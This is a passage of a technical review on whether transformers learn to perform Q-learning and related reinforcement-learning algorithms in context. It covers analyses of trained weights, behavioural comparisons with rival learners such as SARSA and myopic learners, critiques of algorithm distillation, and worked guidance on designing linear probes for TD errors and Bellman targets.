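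This is weaker evidence than the linear-attention result that training discovers the algorithm. The architecture contains a fixed module that multiplies each state's value by γ and copies it to the preceding transition, so the network did not have to learn to compute the bootstrapped value. Training also could not change the weight entries that would overwrite features or rewards. The published matrices come from the point in training when they most resembled the theoretical solution.

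Xie and colleagues also prove that their weights are a global minimiser in the limit where first the context becomes very long and then the network becomes very deep. The proof assumes that each state places more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention on transitions from that same state, or more than 95% when γ = 0.9. Part of the bound on the loss is proportional to L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the number of transitions in the context. For 15 layers and γ = 0.9, this is about 10¹⁵/n, which is too large for the bound to be useful at realistic context lengths, although the actual loss may be far lower.

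### SARSA and actor-critic from a teacher's updates

The studies that add action choice also change the training signal. Their networks read a vector w, which defines the current Q-values, together with a batch of transitions, and must output the new w. The target comes from a teacher, which computes the update with the ordinary formula, and the loss is

½ ‖w_network − w_teacher‖²

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a single layer of linear attention in this way on 5,000 random tasks. With SARSA as the teacher, the cosine similarity between the relevant blocks of the trained matrices and the theoretical solution reached 1.000. It also reached 1.000 with an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a value function together.

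The frozen networks were then run on 100 new tasks. Each network updated w, the new w determined the next actions, and the resulting transitions were fed back into the network. The networks' rewards stayed close to the teacher's over many rounds. On a cliff-walking task unlike those in training, the SARSA network matched its teacher to two decimal places and found the shortest safe path.

These results depended on the input and the attention heads. The actor-critic input included a precomputed quantity that gives the direction for adjusting the policy, and without it the network no longer learned the exact policy update. The network also fell short of its teacher with a single softmax or ReLU attention head, but matched it with two ReLU heads.

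### Q-learning from a teacher's updates

Mo and colleagues used the same kind of training for their two-layer network. The target was one batch update of soft Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.2 and a temperature τ of 0.2. Each task had 9 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.5. They drew the transition probabilities uniformly from all possible distributions, and the rewards, the 36-dimensional features and the starting w uniformly between −1 and 1. The 20 transitions in each context came from a policy that usually took the action with the highest current Q-value and took a random action 10% of the time. Each of five runs covered 46.4 million tasks in batches of 32, or 1.45 million training steps.

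The trained matrices had the predicted structure, most clearly in the block that scores the possible next actions, where the diagonal entries were close to the predicted value of 1/τ = 5. The loss contains no target for these scores, so the network learned to compare next actions without being trained on them directly. The other relations between blocks also held approximately, and the greedy action after the update matched that of ordinary Q-learning nearly 100% of the time.

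The frozen networks also worked on new tasks with a different kind of feature. In training, every state and action had a dense random feature vector, but in the test each had its own entry, as in a Q-table. The networks earned nearly as much reward as the soft Q-learning teacher, and on average more than ordinary Q-learning with the same learning rate.

However, Mo and colleagues gave random starting values only to the sixteen blocks that the computation can use, which contain about 12% of the four matrices' 132,496 entries. They prove that all the other entries stay at zero throughout training. This restriction and the mask that directs each transition to its own next actions leave the network few other ways to produce the target.

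### Why a sharper maximum takes longer to learn

Both teacher-based studies prove that training converges if it starts close enough to a correct solution. For Q-learning, the theorem covers a reduced network with only the six necessary blocks. It assumes that training uses the exact average gradient over all tasks, and that the tasks vary enough for every kind of weight error to affect the output. The distance to the set of correct solutions then shrinks exponentially. In the experiments, training started from small random weights and used noisy batches, which the theorem does not cover, but it still produced the predicted structure.

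The speed depends heavily on the temperature τ. For the random tasks in the experiments, Mo and colleagues prove that at low temperatures, the number of steps needed to reduce the distance by a given factor grows as τ^(−5) in the worst case. With the same step size, halving the temperature can therefore require 32 times as many steps.

A rough calculation shows where the fifth power comes from. Let β be the factor by which the network multiplies the values of next actions before the softmax, so that its correct value is 1/τ. If two next actions differ in value by g, and the better one receives weight p, the soft maximum changes with β at the rate

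g² p(1 − p)

For the robot's two next actions, worth 1 and 2, this rate is 0.0066 at τ = 0.2 and 0.000045 at τ = 0.1. The better action has nearly all the weight, so an error in β hardly affects the output. The effect is noticeable only when two actions are nearly tied, with g about as small as τ. The share of cases that are near-ties is proportional to τ. In these cases, the effect on the output is proportional to τ², so the effect on the squared loss is proportional to τ⁴. Multiplying this by the share of near-ties gives τ⁵.

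The six-block network had the same difficulty. When training was limited to 20.48 million tasks, β was below 1/τ at low temperatures. A network trained to imitate a nearly exact maximum can therefore learn a softer one, even though it has the capacity for the sharper one.

### What the training signal leaves open

| Study | Training signal | Layers with their own weights | Algorithm found in the weights |
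|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TD error of a value estimate | 1, used three times | Batch TD |
| *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | TD error, or the full discounted return | 1, used 30 times | Batch TD |
| Xie and colleagues | TD error of a value estimate | 1, used three times | Softmax-weighted TD |
| Liang and Lai | The teacher's new w | 1 | SARSA, actor-critic |
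| Mo and colleagues | The teacher's new w | 2 | Soft Q-learning |

The first three studies show that a network trained only to predict values well can come to implement a learning algorithm. In the last two, the algorithm was already built into the training target. If the teacher had used SARSA instead of Q-learning, a network that fitted the target would have computed the SARSA update. In the Q-learning experiment, the network learned internal steps for computing the target it was given, including a comparison of next actions that was not directly supervised. The experiment does not show that training for reward or accurate predictions would lead a transformer to Q-learning.

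Training a transformer to imitate behaviour constrains it much less than training it to imitate updates. In the last two studies, the transformer must get all 36 numbers in the new w right. If the target is only the teacher's chosen action, it shows which Q-value is largest, but doubling all the Q-values or adding 10 to each would leave that action the same. Training on reward alone constrains the transformer even less, since any method that earns enough reward will do.

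The closest counterpart to the value-target experiments would be to train a transformer on Q-learning targets for its action values and then examine its weights. Lin and colleagues use such targets in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, but they do not claim that the layers perform Bellman updates. Trained weights therefore provide fairly strong evidence that small linear networks carry out TD policy evaluation. For Q-learning, they show that gradient descent can find the update when the update itself is the training target.

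### What weights reveal that probes do not

Trained weights show how a network combines quantities as well as which ones it represents. In the reduced network of Mo and colleagues, one can recover the teacher's discount and learning rate from the weights. Suppose the layer 2 attention score includes the reward multiplied by −10 and the soft maximum multiplied by −5, and the network multiplies the score by −0.02 when it updates w. The discount is then −5/−10 = 0.5, and the learning rate is −10 × −0.02 = 0.2. In a myopic learner, the soft maximum would have a factor of 0, but a probe might still decode the bootstrapped value from the network simply because states with high rewards tend to lead to other states with high rewards.

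The weights also show the TD error inside this network's attention score, which a probe cannot detect there. They show how that score changes the new w, so no separate experiment is needed to determine whether the network uses it. The conclusion also holds for untested inputs of the same format.

Reading these weights requires knowing what each coordinate means. The researchers chose in advance which entries of a token hold the reward, the features and w. With 20 transitions and 4 actions, the input to the Q-learning network has 101 tokens, each with an assigned role. A transformer given raw histories learns its own representation of states and rewards, and may spread each over many coordinates.

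Weights are also hard to read because many different settings can compute the same update. Even with two layers, the sixteen usable blocks allow so many equivalent solutions that Mo and colleagues restricted their convergence proof to six blocks. Adding heads, layers and MLPs allows still more. The deepest network in these studies has 30 layers, but they all share the same two matrices, so reading its weights is no harder than reading one layer. For a larger transformer trained on actions or rewards, there is usually no known solution to compare the weights with, so researchers have to rely on its choices and activations.

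## Comparing the model's choices with those of Q-learning and its rivals

When nobody can interpret a transformer's weights, its choices are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers can give the transformer and several known algorithms the same history of states, actions and rewards, then check which algorithm's choices are closest to the transformer's. The comparison is informative only where the algorithms choose differently, which they rarely do on many tasks.

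### A task on which the rivals disagree

Suppose each episode starts in a state s with two actions, L and R. L gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while R gives no reward and leads to a state t. In t, "go" gives a reward of 1 and "stop" gives 0, and both end the episode. The agent that produced the history chose "go" on only one in ten visits to t. With γ = 0.9 and plenty of experience, four learners value the actions in s as follows.

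| Learner | Value of L | Value of R | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | R |
| Model-based planner | 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | R |
| SARSA | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average | L |
| Myopic learner | 0.5 | 0 | L |

Q-learning and the planner value state t by its best action. SARSA values it by the actions the agent usually took there, and the myopic learner ignores it. If a transformer prefers R after reading this history, neither SARSA nor the myopic learner describes the transformer well.

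Small changes to the task remove the disagreement. If the agent had chosen "go" on more than 56% of its visits, SARSA would also prefer R. If the reward for "go" were only 0.5, Q-learning would value R at 0.45, and all four learners would prefer L.

Q-learning and the planner end up with the same preferences but reach them at different speeds, so we can distinguish them by their early choices. In a new history that repeats three steps (L in s, R in s, then "go" in t), the planner prefers R after one round. Q-learning with α = 0.2 and initial values of 0 prefers L for the first seven rounds and switches to R in the eighth, when R's value reaches 0.447 and L's reaches 0.416.

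### The order of experience

Order separates them as well. Suppose the history contains only two transitions, R in s and "go" in t. If R comes first, every value in t is still 0 when Q-learning updates R, so Q(s,R) stays at 0. If "go" comes first, Q(t,go) rises to 0.2, and the update for R then gives

Q(s,R) = 0.2 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0) = 0.036

The planner gets 0.9 in both cases, because the two histories contain the same transitions. The myopic learner gets 0 in both.

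Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, explain why this matters for transformers. Some learners need only sums over their past experience. For instance, UCB, a method for choosing among actions with uncertain rewards, needs only the number of times it has tried each action and the total reward from each. Attention can add up such contributions in parallel, and Wu and colleagues prove that three transformer blocks are enough for any fixed maximum length of history. Q-learning cannot in general be reduced to such a sum, because each target depends on the table produced by earlier updates. Their construction for Q-learning applies one block per step, so its depth grows with the history. Both results are upper bounds, and another construction might need fewer layers. Still, they suggest that methods that ignore order may be easier to learn for a transformer that reads a whole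 history at once.

A model whose choices don't depend on the order of transitions could still be carrying out a form of Q-learning. The batch update that Mo and colleagues built into a transformer adds up the TD errors from all transitions, each computed with the weights from before the update, so shuffling the transitions changes nothing. A response to order like the one above is therefore evidence for step-by-step Q-learning, but its absence is evidence against only that version.

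### Finding the closest candidate

Wu and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a general procedure. They choose a list of candidate algorithms, search for histories on which the candidates disagree, and fix that set of histories before looking at the transformer. They then measure the total variation distance between the transformer's action probabilities and each candidate's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If there are only two actions, and the transformer chooses L with probability 0.7 while a candidate chooses it with probability 0.9, the distance is 0.2. The final score is the average distance over all the histories.

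One candidate is guaranteed to be the transformer's closest match if the gap between it and every other candidate is more than twice its distance from the transformer. For example, if every pair of candidates is at least 0.10 apart on average and the transformer is within 0.04 of one of them, it must be at least 0.06 from all the others.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the procedure can distinguish short-sighted from far-sighted behaviour. The transformers had to identify a hidden target by choosing which tools to query, with a penalty for each query. Wu and colleagues trained some on the final outcome and others on a score for immediate progress. They tested both groups on 1,024 histories where a full planner and a rule that looks one query ahead prefer different actions.

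| Training reward | Agrees with the planner | Agrees with the one-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% |

They also raised the number of queries remaining from two to four, while keeping the evidence and the currently available actions the same. This changed the outcome-trained model's action probabilities by 0.187, close to the planner's 0.204, but the other model's by only 0.021. So training on reward can produce either kind of learner, and we can tell them apart using well-chosen histories. However, the task does not test for Q-learning, because the input describes how reliable each tool is, so the model does not have to learn this from rewards.

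Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to imitate a tabular Q-learner with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, on tasks with five states and three actions. Its average distance from the teacher's action probabilities was 0.016, compared with 0.408 for an untrained transformer. When they doubled the history from 16 transitions to 32, the distance rose by 0.051 to 0.067. It rose much less for transformers that imitated UCB (0.010) or a Bayesian planner (0.013). This difference fits the argument about order, although Wu and colleagues say that it does not identify how the transformer computes its choices.

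The best-fitting algorithm is also only the best of those compared. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour and found that its strategies fitted neither standard model-free learning, the family that includes Q-learning, nor standard model-based planning. The transformer stored intermediate computations in its memory tokens and retrieved them when making decisions. If its choices had been compared only with those of Q-learning and a planner, one of the two would still have come out as the closest match.

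### Algorithm distillation and a simpler explanation

The best-known early experiments on transformers that imitate a learning algorithm did not use this kind of comparison. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its whole learning history on each. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from a stretch of history covering several episodes. Because the algorithm improves as it learns, predicting its actions well means predicting better actions than those already in the context. The trained transformer then acted in new tasks with its weights fixed and its own experience as context.

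Their simplest navigation task was Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal. The agent sees only its own coordinates, starts each 20-step episode in the centre, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal. The transformer learned to find the goal and return to it in later episodes. Some improvement appeared with a context of about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to explore.

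Some readers objected that Dark Room needs no general learning algorithm. The 81 possible tasks differ only in the position of the goal, which never moves between episodes. Once the context contains a reward, it also contains the goal's position, so a rule such as "return to where the last reward was, and otherwise wander" would be enough.

This rule also accounts for the other findings. It requires a context long enough to include an earlier success. It would also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed. Its training data rarely showed an expert missing the goal, so it had little chance to learn what to do when a reward doesn't appear.

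The speed of learning is another reason to doubt that the transformer literally carries out Q-learning. A goal in the corner is eight moves from the centre. A Q-learner that started with values of 0 and repeated the same path would need eight successes before the value of its first move changed, whereas the simple rule needs one. Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer learned from less data than the algorithm that had produced its training histories. They attribute this to the algorithm's pooling of experience from many parallel agents, while the transformer learned from the record of one agent at a time. Whatever the reason, a transformer that learns faster than that algorithm is not reproducing its updates one for one.

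Laskin and colleagues also used harder tasks, which answer part of the objection. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of these in training and still came close to the best possible score, so it had clearly not memorised a separate solution for each task. But the rule "return to the key, then to the door" would again be enough to score this well.

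Another test used a bandit task with ten actions. In training, the odd-numbered actions were usually the rewarding ones, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. The transformer did nearly as well as UCB, its teacher, so it was responding to the rewards in its context and not just following the preferences it learned in training. But the task has no changing state, so it cannot distinguish Q-learning from a myopic learner.

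The teacher for the grid tasks was A3C, an actor-critic method. Only the Watermaze, a 3D maze that the agent sees as images, used a Q-learning teacher, DQN, and that task also required the agent to find a fixed hidden place and return to it. These experiments show that a transformer can improve at new tasks by trial and error, but they provide almost no evidence that it does so by Q-learning.

### Later tests and the inference of tasks

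Later work used harder tasks. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) gave the transformer a compressed long-term memory and tested it on the two grid tasks, on bandits with long interruptions, and on simulated robot arms. In the bandit test, the model chose 50 actions, went through a series of irrelevant steps, and then chose 50 more. A model trained with 50 irrelevant steps still matched UCB when tested with 200. A version with a short context and no long-term memory had to start exploring again after the interruption.

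The robot tasks have continuous movements and much richer observations than the grid tasks. But each model learned one type of task, such as reaching or pushing, in which only the positions of objects and goals varied. The teacher for both the robot and the grid tasks was PPO, which adjusts a policy directly and does not learn Q-values. So the results are further evidence that the models learn in context, but not that they do so by Q-learning.

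*XLand-100B* (2024) makes a broader version of this criticism, observing that much research on learning to learn uses either very simple tasks or small sets of hard ones. Its dataset uses grid worlds that combine different rules and goals, so both the rewards and the effects of actions vary between tasks. Remembering a location is not enough to solve these tasks, so they are a better test for a general algorithm.

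Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical account of what algorithm distillation teaches. If x is the history, a the next action and M the unknown task, the model that fits the training data best satisfies

π(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) P(a | x, M)

The model in effect infers which tasks are likely given the history, then acts as the teacher would in those tasks. Task inference is therefore a rival to Q-learning as an explanation of the model's choices.

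Task inference is a more serious rival to Q-learning when the teacher used information that is missing from the history. A tabular Q-learner that starts from zeros chooses its actions from the history alone. Given the history x, its action probabilities are the same for every task M, so P(a | x, M) equals P(a | x), the formula reduces to the teacher's own rule, and inferring the task adds nothing. The teacher did use missing information in the grid experiments of Laskin and colleagues, where 100 agents shared what they learned and the transformer saw the record of only one. That agent might start heading for the goal before its own record contained a reward. A context that cuts off old experience has the same effect. A test for Q-learning in particular should therefore use a simple teacher whose choices follow entirely from a history the model can see.

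### A transformer trained on a Q-learner's choices

Anand and colleagues used such a teacher to train a four-layer transformer with 3.2 million parameters. The training data were 22,000 episodes of tabular Q-learning with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, each lasting 100 to 200 steps in a new random task with two to eight states and two to four actions. After each step, the transformer had to predict the action with the highest Q-value in the new state, according to the teacher's updated table. The training loss included only this action, not the Q-values.

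The model used the same input format as the hand-built network, with one context token for each action. Information from earlier steps could reach it only through these tokens. A discrete version, trained for comparison, could hold only tokens from a fixed vocabulary in its memory.

On histories produced by the teacher, the model with continuous memory chose the teacher's greedy action on 87% of steps, and the discrete version did so on 46%. Random guessing would match that action about 36% of the time if each possible number of actions is equally common. The continuous model also agreed with the teacher more often as an episode went on.

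### Why the first dataset was uninformative

The significance of 87% agreement depends on how often a simpler learner would make the same choices. In an earlier version of their experiment, Anand and colleagues found that a myopic learner gave the same answer as the teacher on 97.6% of steps in the dataset. A transformer that ignored the future completely could have matched the teacher equally often, and only about one step in 40 could have revealed the difference.

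That dataset had episodes of 10 to 50 steps, no noise in the rewards, and a learning rate of 0.1. There were up to 32 combinations of state and action, and the teacher visited many of them only once or twice, so rewards had little chance to affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose the teacher sees a reward of 1 once and then takes an action that leads to the rewarding state. The rewarded action has a value of 0.1, but the action leading to it gets only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Immediate rewards therefore decide nearly every comparison between actions at this stage.

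Anand and colleagues changed the data by doubling the learning rate, lengthening the episodes and adding noise to the rewards, so that a single visit no longer revealed which action was best. They also divided the episodes equally among three types of task. The first used ordinary positive rewards, and the second lowered them all by 0.5, making some negative. In the third, every action in one state gave a reward of 0.9 and every action elsewhere gave −0.1. All actions within a state therefore gave the same average reward, so which one was better depended only on the value of the next state.

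After these changes, the myopic learner and the teacher disagreed on 17% of steps, a large improvement. But a purely myopic model would still agree with the teacher on about 83% of steps, only four points below the transformer's 87%. The transformer's overall agreement rate is therefore weak evidence against myopia, and the stronger test is how it behaves on the steps where the two learners disagree.

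The experiment by Wu and colleagues may have the same weakness. Their Q-learning tasks had 15 combinations of state and action and at most 16 transitions in training, about one per combination. They compared their transformer with an untrained one, not with a myopic learner. The transformer's small distance from the teacher shows that it imitated the teacher's choices well, but those choices may seldom have depended on bootstrapping.

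### Which rule the model follows when the rules differ

The transformer of Anand and colleagues had a second way to score well without Q-learning. After each prediction, the correct action appeared in the input. The best action in a state often stays the same from one visit to the next, so the model could repeat the last correct action shown for each state.

To control for this, Anand and colleagues looked only at steps where copying the last answer would be wrong. They compared Q-learning with three simpler rules: a myopic learner, a learner with γ = 0.5, and choosing the most frequently tried action. For each comparison, they used only the steps where the teacher's choice also differed from the simpler rule's. In all three, the continuous model followed Q-learning more often than the simpler rule, while the discrete model followed the simpler rule more often.

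They then ran Q-learners with many other settings on the same histories, with learning rates (α) from 0.05 to 0.7 and discount factors (γ) from 0 to 0.95. On the selected steps, the continuous model agreed most often with the learner that had the teacher's settings, α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. The discrete version's agreement hardly varied with the settings.

This is the strongest behavioural evidence in the experiment. Neither copying nor myopia would produce a peak at γ = 0.9 on these steps. The peak at α = 0.2 suggests that the model gives recent experience about as much extra weight as the teacher does. At this rate, a Q-learner gives the latest target for an action a weight of 0.2 and a target from ten visits earlier a weight of about 0.02.

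The comparison omits SARSA and model-based planning. A planner that counts transitions weights old and new experience equally, so the peak at α = 0.2 is some evidence against it, but a direct comparison would be better. SARSA should be easy to distinguish from Q-learning in these data because the share of random actions varied from 0 to 100% between episodes. Both rivals could be run on the same histories without any new training.

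### Rewards when the model acts for itself

Anand and colleagues also let the model choose its own actions in 50 new tasks, each with eight states, four actions and 1,000 steps. One action in each state gave a reward of 1, and the others gave 0.05. The researchers replaced the chosen action with a random one 20% of the time to make the learners explore.

| Learner | Share of the optimal return |
|---|---|
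| Tabular Q-learning | 55% |
| Transformer with continuous memory | 44% |
| Transformer with discrete memory | 34% |
| Random policy | 29% |

The continuous model scored a little over halfway between random behaviour and Q-learning. It kept improving well beyond 200 steps, the length of the longest episode in its training. Taking 20% of actions at random limits any learner here to about 86% of the optimal return, so even Q-learning was far from the best possible result.

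These returns show that the model learns from its own experience, but they cannot show that it bootstraps. Every state has an action that gives a reward of 1, the highest in the task, so always taking that action is optimal wherever it leads. A learner that considers only immediate rewards would eventually find the same policy. A task like the one with L and R, where the best first move gives no reward, would be a better test.

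Without random actions, the model reached 27% of the optimal return and tabular Q-learning reached 30%, both close to the random policy's return. This is probably because all average rewards are positive and the Q-table starts at zero. The first action tried in a state usually ends up with a higher estimated value than the untried ones, so a learner that never explores keeps repeating it. With random actions on 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of steps, the model's return rose to 35%, 38%, 44% and 47% of the optimal return, respectively. The model and its Q-learning teacher both do poorly without exploration, but a greedy myopic learner with the same starting values would too.

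Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only imitation of a Q-learner, which leaves open whether Q-learning would emerge in a transformer trained to maximise reward. They also fitted linear probes to the imitator's context tokens to check whether it stores Q-values.

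## How to design linear probes for the parts of a Bellman update

A linear probe for Q-values can reach a high R² even if the transformer does not carry out Q-learning, because the quantities in a Q-learning update depend on one another, on the rewards in the input, and on how long the learner has been running.

### A precedent from linear regression

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a simpler kind of learning. Their transformer read a series of examples, each with an input vector x and a number y = w·x, and had to predict y for a new x. The weights w changed from one series to the next, so the transformer had to infer them from the examples.

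Standard algorithms for this problem multiply each x by its y, add up the products, and use the resulting vector to estimate w. Akyürek and colleagues calculated both the vector and the estimate, then trained probes to recover them from the frozen transformer, with separate probes for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe learned which token positions to read, then applied either a linear map or a small MLP.

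The sum became decodable around layer 7 of 16 and the estimate of w around layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would compute them. Probes on the input layer did badly, so the network must have done some of the computation. The MLP probes beat the linear ones, which suggests that the network stored the quantities nonlinearly, unlike the hand-built transformers in the same paper.

The most useful part of Akyürek and colleagues' design was a second transformer, trained on examples in which every weight was 1. It received the same kind of input but didn't need to learn the weights from it. When they gave this transformer examples with varying weights, the probes had much larger errors. So the original probes' success depended on what the first transformer had learned to do, not just on its architecture or the data.

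### Running a Q-learner beside the network

For Q-learning, the researcher first runs an ordinary tabular Q-learner on exactly the transitions that the network sees. Q-learning is off-policy, so the actions can come from the network, a teacher or a random policy. At each step the researcher records the reward, the current value, the bootstrapped value and the TD error. The current value must come from the table before the update, because the update mixes in part of the Bellman target. For the can-collecting robot, the current value is 0.5, and the updated value of 0.96 already contains a fifth of the target.

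This reference learner needs a learning rate, a discount and starting values. If the network imitates a teacher, these should match the teacher's. If it was trained on reward, nobody knows the right settings, so the researcher has to try several and choose among them using the training tasks. The settings matter because they affect how the table changes over time. But the Bellman update is just the TD error multiplied by the learning rate, and scaling a target by a constant doesn't change a linear probe's R², so probing for one is equivalent to probing for the other.

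The next choice is which token position to probe. In most transformers trained on sequences, the activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a quantity can't appear before the information it depends on. If the history lists each state, action, reward and next state in that order, the limits are as follows.

| Target | Value for the robot | First token with the necessary information |
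|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0.5 | Action |
| Reward | 1 | Reward |
| Bootstrapped value | 1.8 | Next state |
| TD error | 2.3 | Next state |

A probe for the bootstrapped value at the reward token can find only a forecast, based on where the action usually leads.

The best layer is also unknown in advance. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a six-layer transformer for the subgoals behind the behaviour in its training data. After long training, the probes did worse close to the output, so the obvious choice of a layer there would have been poor. Researchers therefore usually fit a probe at every layer, but reporting the best score exaggerates the result if the same data were used to pick the layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, excluded one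 of their older analyses because they had chosen the layer by its test accuracy.

The probe itself is usually a ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation vector at step i and yᵢ is the target. The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with hundreds of inputs can fit noise in the training data. Anand and colleagues fitted a ridge regression from each action's context token, a vector of 256 numbers, to that action's column of the teacher's Q-table. They used half of their eight-state validation episodes to fit the probe and the other half to score it.

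The data should be split by episode because a Q-learning step changes only one entry of the table, so neighbouring steps have nearly identical tables. If they were on both sides of the split, a probe could score well by memorising each episode's table. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of objects, also keeps whole episodes together. If several episodes share a task, the data should be split by task.

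R² can fall far below 0 on new data, and that paper reports every score below −1 as −1. A very negative score means the probe relied on a pattern that no longer held. The activations may still contain the quantity in a form that a differently trained probe could find.

### Why a decodable TD error proves little

For reward r, current value Q and bootstrapped value B, the TD error is δ = r + B − Q. As the robot example showed, a probe can compute the TD error from these terms. If linear probes with weights w_r, w_B and w_Q read r, B and Q perfectly from the same activation vector, a fourth probe with weights w_r + w_B − w_Q reads δ, even if the network never combines them.

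The same relation holds for imperfect probes. The ridge solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where H contains the activations and y the target, both with their means subtracted. This formula is linear in y. If all four probes use the same data and the same λ, the weights of the TD-error probe are exactly w_r + w_B − w_Q. Its predictions contain nothing that the other three didn't already provide.

The TD-error probe's R² can be very different from those of the probes for its parts. Late in learning, the current and bootstrapped values often nearly cancel, so the TD error varies much less than either. Suppose each value has a variance of 1, the TD error has a variance of 0.09, and the probes predict the reward perfectly and each value with an R² of 0.98. If the errors of the two value probes are uncorrelated, the TD-error probe has a mean squared error of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, and its R² is only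 1 − 0.04/0.09 = 0.56. Its R² is lower because small errors in the parts are large compared with the TD error, so the lower score doesn't mean that the network represents the TD error less well than its parts.

A high R² for the TD error can also come from the reward alone. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rest of the TD error, B − Q, is independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01, so a probe that reads only the reward scores

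R² = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90

These numbers are realistic. The noise Anand and colleagues added to each reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 by itself. When a learner starts with a table of zeros, its first TD errors equal the rewards, and B − Q stays small for some time.

A position where the TD error is easier to decode than the terms it is computed from would be real evidence that the network forms the TD error. If r and B − Q are independent and have equal variance, a vector that contains only their sum gives an R² of 1 for the TD error but only 0.5 for the reward. The hand-built network of Wang and colleagues would produce this pattern because it replaces the reward with the TD error in the same entry, but the one by Anand and colleagues would not, because it keeps the terms alongside the result.

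Removing r, B and Q from the activations before probing for r + B − Q doesn't help. If no linear probe can find r, B or Q in what remains, none can find r + B − Q either.

### The maximum is harder to fake

The bootstrapped value is a better target than the TD error. A myopic learner has no use for it, and it contains a maximum, which a linear probe cannot compute. Even so, a probe can get partial credit without any maximum in the activations. Suppose the next state has two actions whose values x and y are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The larger value is

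max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

If the network stores x and y but never compares them, a linear probe can still read the first term. That term accounts for 75% of the variance in the maximum, so the probe scores 0.75 even though the network never computes the maximum.

The remaining 25% comes from the gap |x − y|, and in this example a linear probe with access only to x and y would score 0 on it. A useful baseline is therefore to regress the bootstrapped value directly on the reference learner's values for all the next actions. If a probe on the activations does better than this baseline, the network has probably compared the actions. If it doesn't, the network may still contain a Q-table, but the probe provides no evidence of the step that separates Q-learning from evaluating a fixed policy.

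### Rewards, visit counts and time

Some quantities in the input, most obviously the reward, predict the targets well even if the model runs no learning algorithm. In the trained model of Anand and colleagues, the reward enters as a fixed direction multiplied by r, so a probe at the reward token can read it before the first layer. A high R² there confirms only that the probing code works. A high R² at a later token shows that attention has copied the reward, which a myopic learner would also need.

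Visit counts cause more trouble. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to nothing of value. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, each visit closes a fifth of the gap to 1, so after n visits

Q = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

The value is 0.2 after one visit, 0.67 after five and 0.89 after ten. If every count from 0 to 10 is equally common, a linear function of the visit count fits these values with an R² of 0.92. A network that only counted visits would therefore appear to store Q-values.

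A network may also count visits without having learned to. After each step, Anand and colleagues' model adds a vector to the context token of the chosen action. That vector depends on the current state even when the weights are random, so the context token builds up a rough tally of the states in which the model has taken that action.

One remedy is to change the tasks. If the action gives −1 in half of them, Q is 1 − 0.8ⁿ in some tasks and the negative of this in others, and the count alone no longer predicts it. The mixture of positive and negative rewards in the revised data of Anand and colleagues has some of this effect. They also fitted a probe to the visit counts themselves, and another to

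Q(γ = 0.9) − Q(γ = 0)

which is the difference between the tables of the reference learner and a myopic learner with the same history. In the robot example, the two learners reach 0.96 and 0.6 from the same starting table. The difference of 0.36 is the learning rate times the bootstrapped value, 0.2 × 1.8. This target isolates bootstrapping from immediate reward, but not from visit counts, since with positive rewards the bootstrapped part also grows with experience. It can also underrate a network that stores the full Q-values and has no separate copy of the myopic ones to subtract.

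Time in the episode has a similar effect. Suppose the average Q-value rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an episode, and individual values scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The step number alone then predicts Q-values with an R² of 0.89. Scoring the probe separately at each step removes this advantage.

A more general remedy is to fit a baseline regression on everything simple that might predict the target, such as the latest reward, the average reward for the same state and action, the visit count and the step number. A second regression then uses the same predictors plus the activations. The share of the remaining variance that the activations explain is

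partial R² = (R²_both − R²_baseline) / (1 − R²_baseline)

If the baseline reaches 0.90 and adding the activations raises this to 0.95, the partial R² is 0.5. The baseline should be as strong as possible. For visit counts, it should include 0.8ⁿ as well as n. Otherwise, the partial R² will include a nonlinear effect that the visit count alone explains. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies the same principle to probes that test whether a language model has seen a benchmark in training. It requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items.

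This correction can hide Q-learning that is present. Q-values depend on rewards and counts, so in some tasks the baseline explains nearly all of their variance, even for a network that runs Q-learning perfectly. A low partial R² is then inconclusive, and the researcher needs tasks in which the next state affects Q-values more.

### Controls for the network

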